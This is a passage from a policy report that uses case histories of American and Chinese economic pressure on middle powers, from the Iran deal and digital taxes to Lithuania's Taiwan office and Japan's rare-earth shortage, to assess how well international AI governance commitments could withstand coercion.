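Opponents stopped the shipping price before it bound anyone. In the next five cases, governments had already signed an agreement, passed a law or announced a policy when the pressure came, so they had something to lose by reversing course. Three of the cases concern national or EU laws rather than treaties, but they are still comparable because the EU's AI Act is also a law.

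### The Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and admitted inspectors, and in return the United States, the EU and the UN lifted sanctions. On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from it, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. His administration restored American sanctions by November and demanded that everyone else stop doing business with Iran. Britain, France and Germany, the three European states in the deal, refused to leave it, but their companies left Iran.

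Secondary sanctions, which apply even to dealings with no American link, explain the difference. The US government has no authority over a French company that builds a gas plant in Iran with French staff and euros, but it can cut that company off from American banks and customers, and do the same to any bank that handles the company's money. For almost any large company, the American market is worth more than the Iranian one.

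Within eight days, the French oil company Total said it would abandon an Iranian gas project worth nearly $5 billion unless Washington gave it a waiver, which it never got. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing and American investors held over 30 percent of its shares, while it had spent less than €40 million on the project. Clingendael's *European performance* notes that Iranian banks also lost access to the global payment system, despite EU protests. EU trade with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019, and money transfers practically stopped, as Radio Zamaneh reported.

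The EU responded in August 2018 by extending its blocking statute, a 1996 law that bans compliance with listed foreign sanctions, to the restored American sanctions. The statute also stops European courts from enforcing foreign rulings based on those sanctions. A company that loses money because of the sanctions can sue whoever caused the loss. A company that would suffer serious damage by defying the sanctions can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

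The statute's penalties were far too small to change a company's decision. Each EU member sets its own, and Germany's maximum fine was €500,000. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay the United States $8.9 billion for handling dollar payments that broke American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The statute is also hard to enforce, because a company can say that it left Iran for commercial reasons. In a 2021 case about a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary that had cut off an Iranian bank, the EU's top court ruled that if the evidence points to compliance with American sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. But the court also told national courts to consider whether keeping the contract would harm the company disproportionately, and the Telekom group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

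The three governments also built a payment channel, INSTEX, to let companies trade with Iran without dollars or cross-border transfers. If a German company sold medicine to Iran and an Italian company bought Iranian pistachios, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller through INSTEX. In Iran, the medicine buyer would pay the pistachio seller through a sister company. The system needed trade in both directions, but Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil, which had made up most of its imports from Iran.

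According to Clingendael, INSTEX took until January 2019 to set up and another 14 months to complete a transaction, by which time its founders had narrowed its scope from general commerce to humanitarian goods. Its only transaction was a sale of blood treatment medicine worth about €500,000, described in Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. The ten European shareholders liquidated the company in March 2023.

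The European governments and Iran blamed each other for the failure of INSTEX. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) says that European exporters wanted to use the channel and Iran blocked it for political reasons. An Iranian spokesman quoted by the Financial Tribune replied that the Europeans had never put money or long-term credit into it. Both accounts may be right. Iran had little reason to cooperate with a channel for medicine when it wanted to sell oil, and the Europeans couldn't make their refiners buy it. A US Treasury official had also warned in 2019 that INSTEX and its staff might lose access to the American financial system.

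The British, French and German governments themselves held out much longer. In January 2020 the Trump administration threatened a 25 percent tariff on European cars unless the three governments formally accused Iran of breaking the nuclear deal, and they made the accusation that month. Germany's defence minister confirmed the threat. But Iran had just said it would ignore the deal's limits on its centrifuges, and European officials said they had already decided to act. Later that year the three governments refused to support an American attempt to bring back UN sanctions. They brought the sanctions back in 2025, when Iran was far outside the deal's limits and the United States also wanted the sanctions restored.

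For seven years, the United States failed to make three allies leave the Iran nuclear deal, but it got most of what it wanted in the first year. The deal had offered Iran trade in exchange for limits on its nuclear program, and only companies, not the allied governments, could supply that trade. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

### The EU's charge on foreign airlines

From January 2012 the EU required every airline using its airports to hold permits for the carbon dioxide from each entire flight. An airline flying from Beijing to Frankfurt needed permits for its emissions over Siberia as well as those over Germany. It would get most of the permits free and buy the rest, at a likely cost of a few euros per ticket. Foreign governments objected less to the price than to the EU charging for emissions outside its own airspace. The EU's top court had rejected that objection in December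 2011, in a case brought by US airlines.

The same month, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood wrote to the Commission that the United States would take "appropriate action" if the EU went ahead. In February 2012, 23 governments, including the United States, China, India, Russia and Japan, met in Moscow and signed a list of possible countermeasures, such as extra charges on European airlines and a review of their flying rights. Congress then worked on a bill to let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to take part.

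China went furthest, barring its airlines from joining the scheme without government permission. Airbus said that Beijing was also holding up aircraft orders worth as much as $14 billion. Airbus and several European airlines then wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain to warn of job losses. Total had been able to drop its gas project itself, but these companies needed governments to drop the scheme.

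On 12 November 2012 the Commission proposed to suspend the charge for flights to and from other continents. Its stated reason was that the UN's aviation agency had just agreed to work on a global measure, which the EU had always said it would prefer. That was true, but the agency had been discussing the subject for fifteen years and had agreed only to set up another group. The promise of a global scheme gave the EU a respectable way to retreat and probably affected the timing. The EU probably would not have suspended the charge without the threats, since the agency's members were largely the governments making them.

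The EU suspended the charge before any airline had to hand over permits for a long-haul flight. It presented the suspension as a one-year pause, then extended it repeatedly, to the end of 2026. Flights within Europe stayed in the scheme, but they produced only about a quarter of the emissions the original law would have covered. In 2016, the UN agency adopted a much weaker global scheme that makes airlines offset only the growth in their emissions.

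Because so many powers objected, the case can't show what the United States could have done alone. It does show the risk that Washington and Beijing will both oppose AI rules that reach beyond a middle power's borders. Together they can threaten both aircraft orders and air routes, and the EU then has no other large market to turn to.

### Digital services taxes and the global minimum tax

A digital services tax is a charge on what large technology companies earn from users in a country, even if they have no office there. Most of the companies that pay are American. USTR (2021), the American trade agency, found that the taxes of Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain discriminated against American companies, as it had already found of France's. The first Trump administration announced 25 percent tariffs on French goods and immediately suspended them, and the Biden administration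 did the same with the other six countries. *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (Allen, Leiter and colleagues, 2025) describes the truce of October 2021, under which the European states would drop their taxes once a new global tax system replaced them. The new system never took effect, and the United States never imposed the tariffs.

Canada introduced its digital services tax later and abandoned it quickly. The tax took 3 percent of a company's digital revenue above $20 million a year from Canadian users. It applied to revenue from 2022 onward, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks, called the tax a "blatant attack" and said he would set a new tariff on Canadian goods within a week, according to Zawya's *Canada rescinds digital services tax in bid to advance trade talks* (2025). Two days later the Canadian government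 halted collection and promised to repeal the tax. Its aim was to reach a wider deal by 21 July, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025).

Few cases link a threat to a concession so clearly. Canadian business groups had opposed the tax, and the government had always said it preferred a multilateral agreement, but neither fact explains why the government dropped the tax the day before payments were due.

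Canada got much less than it hoped for, and there was no deal by 21 July. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent, and in October he broke off talks again, this time over a television advertisement. Parliament still approved the repeal of its digital tax in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026) reports. In the exit model, *q* is the chance of being punished even after giving in, and Canada's government seems to have underestimated it. The tariffs might have been higher still if Canada had kept the tax, but other governments could see that conceding had not ended the dispute.

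The European digital services taxes survived pressure from the same president. CCIA, an American industry association that opposes the taxes and has an incentive to stress their cost, estimates in *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) that Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria collected about $3.6 billion in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024. Italy also widened its tax in 2025 by removing the minimum digital revenue a company had to earn there before it owed the tax.

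Part of the reason is that Canada depends more on the American market. About three quarters of its goods exports go to the United States, compared with roughly a sixth of Britain's. The four EU members also share a trade policy, so a tariff on one of them could bring a response from all 27, possibly through the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument. By 2025 Washington had also been announcing tariffs over these taxes for five years without collecting any, which should have lowered European finance ministries' estimate of *p*. And the European governments had revenue to lose, while Canada had not yet collected any from its tax.

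Other governments made concessions. According to a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026), India ended its tax on digital advertising, and Malaysia and some of its neighbours agreed not to tax American social media platforms. Turkey cut its digital services tax from 7.5 to 5 percent for 2026 and will cut it to 2.5 percent in 2027, according to the Tax Foundation. That may have been a concession to Washington, but the only evidence is the timing.

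In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026)). The EU had ratified one of those deals the day before (Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026)). The five taxes were still in force in July. But Trump's post complained about countries that were "close to" introducing a tax, so he may have been aiming at governments such as Poland's, which had a draft bill. If Poland quietly drops its bill, the case will be missing from the record because of the selection effect.

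Unlike the single countries that had held out, a large coalition gave way on the global minimum tax. Under a 2021 pact, governments agreed that multinationals should pay at least 15 percent in every country where they operate. Three rules enforce this minimum. The country where the profit arises can top up its own tax to 15 percent. If it doesn't, the company's home country can collect the difference. If neither does, any other participating country where the company operates can collect it.

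In 2025 the Trump administration demanded that American companies be exempt from the second and third rules. Congress was considering a provision, section 899, that would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. On 28 June the other G7 members accepted a "side-by-side" system that fully excluded American groups from both rules, and the G7 statement (2025) called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* announced that all 147 countries and jurisdictions in the negotiations had agreed to a package along these lines. At first, only the United States qualified for the main exemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026).

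The official reason was that the United States already has its own minimum taxes. This reason has some merit, but the American rules are looser in some respects, and governments already knew about them when they made the pact. The threat of section 899 better explains the timing.

The exemption resembles the immunity agreements over the ICC, but Washington obtained it in one negotiation instead of a hundred. It does not affect the first rule, so if an American company books profits in Ireland at a low rate, Ireland can still raise the tax to 15 percent. As with the airlines, the members gave up the part of the rule that reached beyond their own territory and kept the rest.

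*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), treats digital services taxes as a precedent for how the United States or China might veto a tax on the use of AI models. It proposes that willing states form a coalition, because a joint tax would be harder to veto than a national one. The record on tax is less encouraging, since the coalition of 147 that negotiated the minimum tax gave the United States an exemption, while Austria has kept its own 5 percent tax on online advertising since 2020. A coalition gives a great power a single text to amend, though the United States took part in the minimum tax negotiations and would not be part of a coalition of the willing.

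### The nuclear weapons ban treaty

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained (Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*). The nuclear-armed states stayed away. By October 2020 the treaty was close to the 50 ratifications it needed to take effect, and the US government wrote to members asking them to leave. In the letter, which the Associated Press obtained, the government said the treaty "turns back the clock on verification and disarmament" (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020)). It acknowledged the members' right to join but told them they had made "a strategic error" (Arms Control Association's *Ban Treaty Set to Enter Into Force*).

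No member is known to have withdrawn. The fiftieth ratification came within days of press reports of the letter, and the treaty took effect in January 2021. By November 2026, 101 countries, more than half of the world's states, had joined or signed, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*.

This is a very weak test of coercion because the published passages of the letter contain a major demand but no specific threat. Members had no nuclear weapons to give up, and leaving would have embarrassed them at home and abroad for no reward. In the exit model, *p* × *c* was close to zero, so almost any *v* was enough to keep them in.

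Earlier American pressure on other states mattered more. In October 2016 the United States sent its NATO allies a memo urging them to vote against opening negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them did. No NATO member has joined the treaty, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia. These governments rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence, and some host them, so most would probably have refused without the memo.

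Sweden is a more informative case because it wasn't in NATO at the time and had voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. Swedish newspapers then reported that the American defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart that signing would damage military cooperation. In 2019 Sweden's government announced that it would not sign. An official inquiry had advised against signing, partly because of defects in the text, and Russia's behaviour had made American help more valuable. Still, Sweden voted for an agreement and then decided not to join after the United States objected, and a count of withdrawals alone would leave out such a case.

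The treaty has survived with little effect on the nuclear powers, because it doesn't bind states outside it. An AI agreement among countries without frontier developers could survive in the same way, gaining members without affecting the models those members worry about.

### New Zealand's nuclear-free policy

New Zealand's Labour government came to power in 1984 promising to keep out nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships. The US Navy never said which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. In February 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because it couldn't be sure the ship had none aboard. The Reagan administration demanded that New Zealand admit American ships on the usual terms. When New Zealand refused, the administration cancelled joint exercises and shared less intelligence with it. In August 1986 the United States formally suspended its promise to defend New Zealand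 under the ANZUS treaty, their alliance with Australia.

New Zealand then wrote the policy into law in 1987. The opposition National Party had criticised the ban, but accepted it before winning the 1990 election and kept it afterwards. The United States gradually restored military ties, and in 2016 an American warship visited for the first time in more than thirty years, with the law still in force.

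Washington carried out its threat against New Zealand, which felt the effects for decades. But the alliance mattered less to New Zealand than to most American allies. It had no hostile power nearby, and Australia, which stayed in the alliance, remained a close military partner. New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships was also popular and easy for voters to understand, so a retreat would have hurt the government politically. The Reagan administration also ruled out trade retaliation, which would have hurt a farming country much more than the loss of naval exercises.

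A dispute with France in the same years, also under Prime Minister David Lange, suggests how much that choice of pressure mattered. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. Two of the agents pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences. Lange said he would not trade the two agents. France then held up some imports from New Zealand and could have obstructed its butter sales to Britain, which depended on a quota the European Community was about to renew.

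In July 1986, after UN mediation, New Zealand handed the two agents to France for three years' confinement on a Pacific atoll. France apologised, paid $7 million and agreed not to oppose the butter quota. It brought both agents home early, and an arbitration panel later found that France had broken the agreement.

France, which would count as a middle power today, got New Zealand to give in by threatening one export, while the United States failed to do so by ending an alliance. The cases aren't fully comparable, because New Zealand received an apology and money for giving up two prisoners, whereas Washington offered nothing in return for lifting the ban. The release also happened once, while admitting nuclear ships would have reopened the argument with every visit. Still, the outcomes fit the exit model, since *c* was large for butter and small for the alliance, and *v* was larger for the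 ban than for holding the prisoners. A government that withstands pressure on its security may well give in to pressure on its farmers, so its response to one kind of pressure is weak evidence of how it would respond to another.

### The cases compared

| Commitment | Threat or punishment | Outcome | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal, European governments | Tariffs on cars, 2020 | Stayed until 2025 | They thought the deal was working |
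| Iran deal, European companies | Secondary sanctions | Left within months | Iran was already a difficult market |
| EU charge on foreign airlines | Lost aircraft orders, limits on flying rights | Suspended for long-haul flights | Hope of a global scheme |
| Canada's digital tax | End of trade talks, new tariffs | Repealed | Business opposition at home |
| Five European digital taxes | Tariffs, announced but never imposed | Kept | The global replacement never came |
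| Global minimum tax | Higher US taxes on foreign investors | American groups exempt from two of three rules | The US has minimum taxes of its own |
| Nuclear ban treaty, members | A letter, no known penalty | No known withdrawals | Membership cost them nothing |
| New Zealand's ship ban | Loss of the alliance, carried out | Kept | Safe location, popular policy |

The cases in this table can show how pressure reaches its target, but it would be a mistake to turn them into a success rate. The Iran deal is a failure for Washington if judged by what governments did and a success if judged by trade. Splitting the tax dispute into three rows adds two American successes and one failure, although it was partly a single quarrel. The cases are also famous ones, chosen because they differ from each other and left good records. A random sample would contain many more routine disputes over customs rules,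 so statistics from sanctions databases remain the better source for how often threats work.

### Commitments that depend on private firms

The Iran case suggests that pressure from a great power will break a commitment sooner when private firms have to carry it out. A firm counts only its own losses, gets almost none of the benefit of a safer world, and can leave without a debate in parliament. The nuclear ban treaty and New Zealand's ship ban are consistent with this, since officials could carry out both without help from any company that Washington could punish.

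The taxes don't fit this pattern, because private firms pay them and have paid more each year while their own government demanded repeal. Google can't leave France as easily as Total left Iran, because it earns far more there than the tax costs and French authorities can penalise it for not paying. Airlines behaved similarly in 2012, when more than 1,200 of them, including the American ones, reported their emissions to the EU as the law required. Ten refused, eight from China and two from India, whose governments had told them not to cooperate.

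All five cases better fit a narrower rule, that firms obey whichever government can hurt them more. A commitment that relies on firms is therefore fragile when that government is the great power. Governments do not always hold out longer than firms. Canada gave way in two days, faster than Total, because the threat was to the whole country's exports. The difference between the two is that a great power has to persuade a government to change its policy, but it can stop a company from cooperating while the policy stays in place.

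Compute monitoring would rely on several kinds of firms. A Japanese company that runs data centres only in Japan would probably report its chips if Japanese law required it, unless Washington threatened its supply of new ones. An American cloud company in Japan would be in the same position as the Chinese airlines, because its home government could forbid it to admit inspectors. Japan could respond by closing the company's data centres, but Japanese businesses would lose the computing power. Customs records of imported chips would be harder to disrupt, since Japan's own officials collect them.

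## Case histories: Chinese trade pressure on middle powers

Chinese pressure has often been harder to identify than the American threats over taxes, airlines and Iran. American officials usually announced their threats, while the Chinese government tends to deny that it is punishing anyone. Border officials may hold salmon for extra health checks, or a fire inspector may close a supermarket. Scholars call such measures informal sanctions, meaning that a government disrupts trade for a political purpose without using a sanctions law or admitting its aim.

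The American think tank CNAS (2018) found that China typically enforced ordinary rules selectively, stepped up customs inspections, used state media to encourage boycotts and pressured individual companies. In the cases where China acted alone, its target was always a democracy. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) also lists limits on tourism, and says the measures mostly hit farm products, consumer goods and industries that people associate with the target country.

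According to research summarised by Vanhoeymissen (2025), informal measures help China avoid legal challenges and limit diplomatic damage. China can also relax them without publicly backing down. But they leave weaker evidence of coercion, since goods may fail an inspection for reasons unrelated to politics.

China has more recently added formal tools, including published sanctions and export controls, as The Diplomat's *China’s Post-2018 Economic Statecraft* (2025) describes. *China’s sanctions gambit* (Bohman, Wong and Ferguson, 2025) reports that China used both against the United States in the trade war of early 2025. The change matters because most informal measures reduce a country's sales to China, whereas export controls restrict its supplies from China. A country that loses a customer can look for another, but it may have no other source of a material that only China produces in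 quantity.

### Norway and the Nobel Peace Prize

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave its peace prize to Liu Xiaobo, a jailed Chinese dissident. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government doesn't control it and couldn't take the prize back. China froze political contacts and shelved a free trade agreement. It also slowed health checks on Norwegian salmon and tightened import licensing for it.

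Norway's exports to China mostly kept growing, so early studies concluded that the sanctions had done little. *Too big to fault?* (Kolstad 2016) estimated how much Norway would have exported without them. It used a "synthetic" Norway that resembled the real one before 2010, built from Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and a very small share of the United States. Real exports were 3 percent below the synthetic ones in 2011, 22 percent below in 2012 and 16 percent below in 2013, then almost caught up in 2014. Only the 2012 gap was large enough to distinguish from chance.

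Kolstad estimated the total loss at between $780 million and $1.3 billion, well under 1 percent of Norway's total exports in those years. Fish accounted for $125 million to $176 million of the loss, counting only direct sales. Chen and Garcia (2015), in *China's Salmon Sanction*, also counted salmon that traders rerouted or smuggled through Hong Kong and Vietnam, and found that Norway was selling more salmon to China than before.

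Researchers disagree about the political effect. Kolstad found that Norway's agreement with China in UN votes on human rights rose by 6.5 percentage points in 2011 compared with its synthetic twin. The rise came from one resolution out of 19, on racism, and the gap disappeared the next year. This is weak evidence for Kolstad's conclusion that Norway traded human rights positions for market access. In 2014 the Norwegian government refused to meet the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader. Chen and Garcia attribute this to the sanctions, while Kolstad thinks Norway might have refused anyway.

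Norway made its clearest concession in December 2016, in the joint statement that ended the dispute, published in full by Xinhua as *Statement of China and Norway on normalization of bilateral relations* (2016). Norway didn't apologise for the prize, but it promised not to support actions that undermine China's "core interests" and to "do its best to avoid any future damage to the bilateral relations". The two countries immediately resumed trade talks, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Full normalisation of relations with China* (2016). The fish trade has since flourished, and WeAreAquaculture's *2025, the year of the Norwegian seafood boom in China* reports that China has also agreed to admit live Norwegian crab.

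### South Korea and the missile-defence system

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The system was meant to defend against North Korea, but China feared that its radar could monitor Chinese territory and weaken China's nuclear deterrent. After the Korean conglomerate Lotte provided land for the site, Chinese authorities closed 74 of Lotte's 112 supermarkets in China, citing fire safety and similar rules. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by 48 percent in 2017.

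South Korea's exports to China nevertheless grew by 14 percent that year, because China spared the memory chips and chemicals that its own factories needed. The Hyundai Research Institute estimated that the dispute cost South Korea $7.5 billion, or 0.5 percent of its economic output, and cost China $880 million. The damage fell mainly on businesses that couldn't easily go elsewhere. Lotte couldn't move its supermarkets out of China the way an exporter can ship cosmetics to Vietnam instead, and it sold them in 2018.

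On 30 October 2017 South Korea's foreign minister told parliament that the country was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American-led missile-defence network, and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into an alliance. China's foreign ministry called these statements "pledges", according to Xinhua's *China values ROK pledges on THAAD deployment* (2017). The next day the two governments agreed to restore normal relations.

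Stangarone (2017), in *Why China Lost Its Battle with South Korea Over THAAD*, counted the outcome as a Chinese failure because the battery stayed. Critics in South Korea called the country's assurances to China a disgraceful surrender, according to APLN's *Controversy Over "Three Noes" on THAAD and National Interest*. A 2017 review by Stangarone, summarised in KEI (2019), found that the assurances mostly restated existing policy. They also had little legal force. When China demanded in 2022 that a new South Korean government keep them, the government replied that missile defence was a matter of "security sovereignty", according to Asia Business Daily.

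The assurances didn't bring all the trade back either. China did not agree to relax its discriminatory reviews of Korean films and games until November 2026, according to 최 (2026) in *한한령 사실상 해제 수순…한중 문화교류 전면 복원 급물살*. Even then, the two sides had not settled whether Korean pop groups could hold concerts in China (Ji, 2026, *Seoul sees Hallyu ban easing, but K-Pop concerts are another matter*).

### Australia and the search for other buyers

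Australia had already angered China by keeping Huawei out of its 5G networks when it called in April 2020 for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. In May China imposed a tariff of about 80 percent on Australian barley and suspended imports from four beef processors. Restrictions on coal, wine, cotton, copper ore, timber and lobster followed.

Wickes, Adams and Brown (2021), in *Economic Coercion by China*, estimated that Australia lost A$6.6 billion in sales to China between July 2020 and February 2021, nearly half of it in coal. *Chinese trade sanctions against Australia* (2024) puts the loss at A$3 billion in 2020, rising to A$31 billion in 2022. Neither estimate subtracts what exporters sold elsewhere instead. The 2022 figure also reflects that year's unusually high coal prices.

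Barley illustrates trade diversion, in which exporters find new buyers. China had been buying 76 percent of Australia's barley exports. After the tariff, it bought more from Canada and France, which had little to spare and left their usual customers short. Australian exporters sold to those customers instead, and reached 25 markets in 2020 (Beef Central). Diversion works for standard goods with a world market because a buyer that changes supplier leaves unmet demand elsewhere. Finding new markets still costs businesses money, which economic models can miss. *Quantifying the impact of Chinese coercion on key Australian commodity exports* (Adams 2023) points out that modelling by Australia's Productivity Commission left out this spending.

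Australia was also lucky that China couldn't replace Australian iron ore and that mineral prices reached record highs. UTS's *Australia’s luck in handling Chinese trade coercion* reports that Australia's total exports to China in the first half of 2021 beat the previous record by 36 percent. Few middle powers sell anything that China needs as badly.

*Exploring the Domestic Foundations of Chinese Economic Sanctions* (Waldron, Lim and Ferguson, 2022) reports that Australia had made no policy concessions by October 2022. The Labor government elected that May softened its tone but kept the Huawei ban. In 2023 it suspended Australia's complaint about barley at the World Trade Organization (WTO) while China reviewed the tariff, and dropped the complaint once China removed the tariff. A similar arrangement ended the wine tariffs in March 2024. China may have avoided two embarrassing rulings, but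 Australia got the tariff removals it had sought at the WTO. China lifted the last major restrictions in December 2024.

### Lithuania and the name of an office

In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan's offices elsewhere usually use the name of Taiwan's capital, Taipei. China downgraded diplomatic relations with Lithuania, and Lithuanian goods got stuck at Chinese ports.

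China bought only about 1 percent of Lithuania's exports, so it also pressed multinational companies, including German ones, to stop using Lithuanian parts in products they sold to China. The pressure resembled American secondary sanctions, but without a published rule that a company could challenge. The European Commission reported that Lithuania's exports to China fell by 80 percent in the first ten months of 2022 compared with a year earlier.

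The EU brought a WTO case in January 2022. It suspended the case two years later, and the panel's authority lapsed in January 2025 without a ruling. A complaint about informal pressure depends on evidence from companies, and companies that want to keep selling in China have little reason to provide it.

Lithuania kept the office's name throughout, but in mid-2026 its leaders set out to restore normal relations with China within six months, according to Samoškaitė's *Why Lithuania’s China reset may be harder than for other countries* (2026). The foreign ministry then asked Taiwan to rename the office, and Taiwan refused. President Gitanas Nausėda said Lithuania could decide alone. The foreign minister had accredited the office by ministerial order, so another order could change its status. The head of parliament's foreign affairs committee said there was no plan to close it, according to Daily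 Baltic's *Motuzas says Lithuania has no plan to close Taiwan office* (2026).

Renaming the Taiwan office may not satisfy China. *Lithuania reportedly seeks Taiwan island office renaming* (Zhao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes an expert who wants concrete steps rather than words. It is also uncertain how much the trade pressure contributed to Lithuania's change of mind, because it had peaked four years earlier.

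### The Netherlands and Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked an emergency law that let it block decisions at Nexperia, because it feared Wingtech would move production and know-how out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

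On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. Carmakers soon warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America. China began granting exemptions in November, after a trade truce with the United States, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

The suspension was a retreat within seven weeks, but only a partial one, because the court's measures stayed in force. It also followed China's first concession, so it was closer to an exchange than a surrender.

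The dispute over Nexperia continues in Chinese and Dutch courts. China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) belonging to Nexperia and another Dutch company. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or risk penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

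### Japan and rare earths

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would allow Japan to use its armed forces. China warned its citizens not to visit Japan and reimposed a ban on Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses, without saying which goods (Chavez (2026), in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*).

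Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, have become the main problem for Japan. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) cites Chinese customs data showing that China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. Yttrium goes into protective coatings for jet engines and chip-making machines. Shipments of dysprosium and terbium oxides, which help magnets withstand heat, have almost stopped. On 2 December, *中 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태* (유, 2026) reported a warning from twelve experts, including former senior officials, that Japan may have to ration rare earths among its industries.

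Trade diversion is little help against the kind of concentrated supply that Clayton and colleagues describe, and China controls most of the world's supply of these metals. Japan is recycling more and has joined a G7 pledge to depend less on single suppliers by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). New mines and refineries take years to build.

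Takaichi hasn't withdrawn the remark, but three days after making it, before China imposed the main trade measures, she said she would avoid describing specific scenarios in future. China says its controls are lawful and meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization". Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026) also mentions a Financial Times report that Japan had asked the United States to help get the controls eased. A government that needs American help against China will find it hard to defy Washington over AI.

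### What governments kept and what they promised

| Country | Kept | Gave or offered |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | The prize, which its government couldn't revoke | Promise not to support actions against China's core interests |
| South Korea | The THAAD battery | Assurances about more batteries, missile-defence networks and alliances |
| Australia | Its Huawei ban | Its WTO complaints, in return for an end to the tariffs |
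| Lithuania | The office and, so far, its name | A request to Taiwan to change the name |
| Netherlands | The court's measures at Nexperia | Suspension of the government's order |
| Japan | The prime minister's remark | Less explicit statements in future |

Only the Dutch government reversed one of its own decisions soon after the pressure began, and its case involved parts that carmakers needed within weeks. China obtained promises about future conduct more easily. Promising restraint carries little political penalty because voters don't notice when a second missile battery never arrives, as they would if the government removed the first.

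China may value such promises more than a reversal, because they can prevent the next dispute. The promises are also hard to count. Kolstad cites research by Fuchs and Klann, who found that a country's exports to China fell by about 17 percent on average in the year its leaders met the Dalai Lama and the year after. A government that quietly declined a meeting to avoid such a loss would be another case missing from the record because of the selection effect.

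The timing fits badly with Morgan and Kobayashi's idea that sanctions lose force once companies have adjusted. Norway signed its statement two years after its exports had recovered, and Lithuania asked for the new name long after its exporters had adjusted. Both governments wanted to end a diplomatic freeze, which doesn't end when companies find new customers. An AI agreement that survives its first year of Chinese pressure could therefore still lose a member after a change of government.

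Promises of restraint would also do more harm to an AI agreement than they did to South Korea's defences. A missile battery keeps working without any new decision, but members of a monitoring agreement would have to keep inspecting new data centres and updating the compute threshold. A member could stay in the agreement and still make it ineffective by assuring Beijing that it would not support further inspections, stricter limits or new members.

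### Which AI commitments Beijing would have reason to attack

These disputes began over Taiwan, a dissident, a radar, control of a company and an inquiry into China's conduct, and none was about joining or leaving a treaty. China doesn't oppose AI governance as such, since it signed the Bletchley declaration and has launched its own international AI organisation. It would have little reason to punish a country for testing models or reporting incidents, especially under rules that bind American companies equally. But its general support for governance doesn't guarantee that it will back a particular measure, as its vote to delay the shipping price showed.

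Taiwan is the most obvious source of trouble. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a register of chips would have a large gap without its data. Lithuania lost trade with China over one word in the name of an office, and admitting Taiwan to a treaty as a state would be far more provocative. Members could instead admit Taiwan under a label like "separate customs territory", as the WTO did, or collect the data directly from manufacturers.

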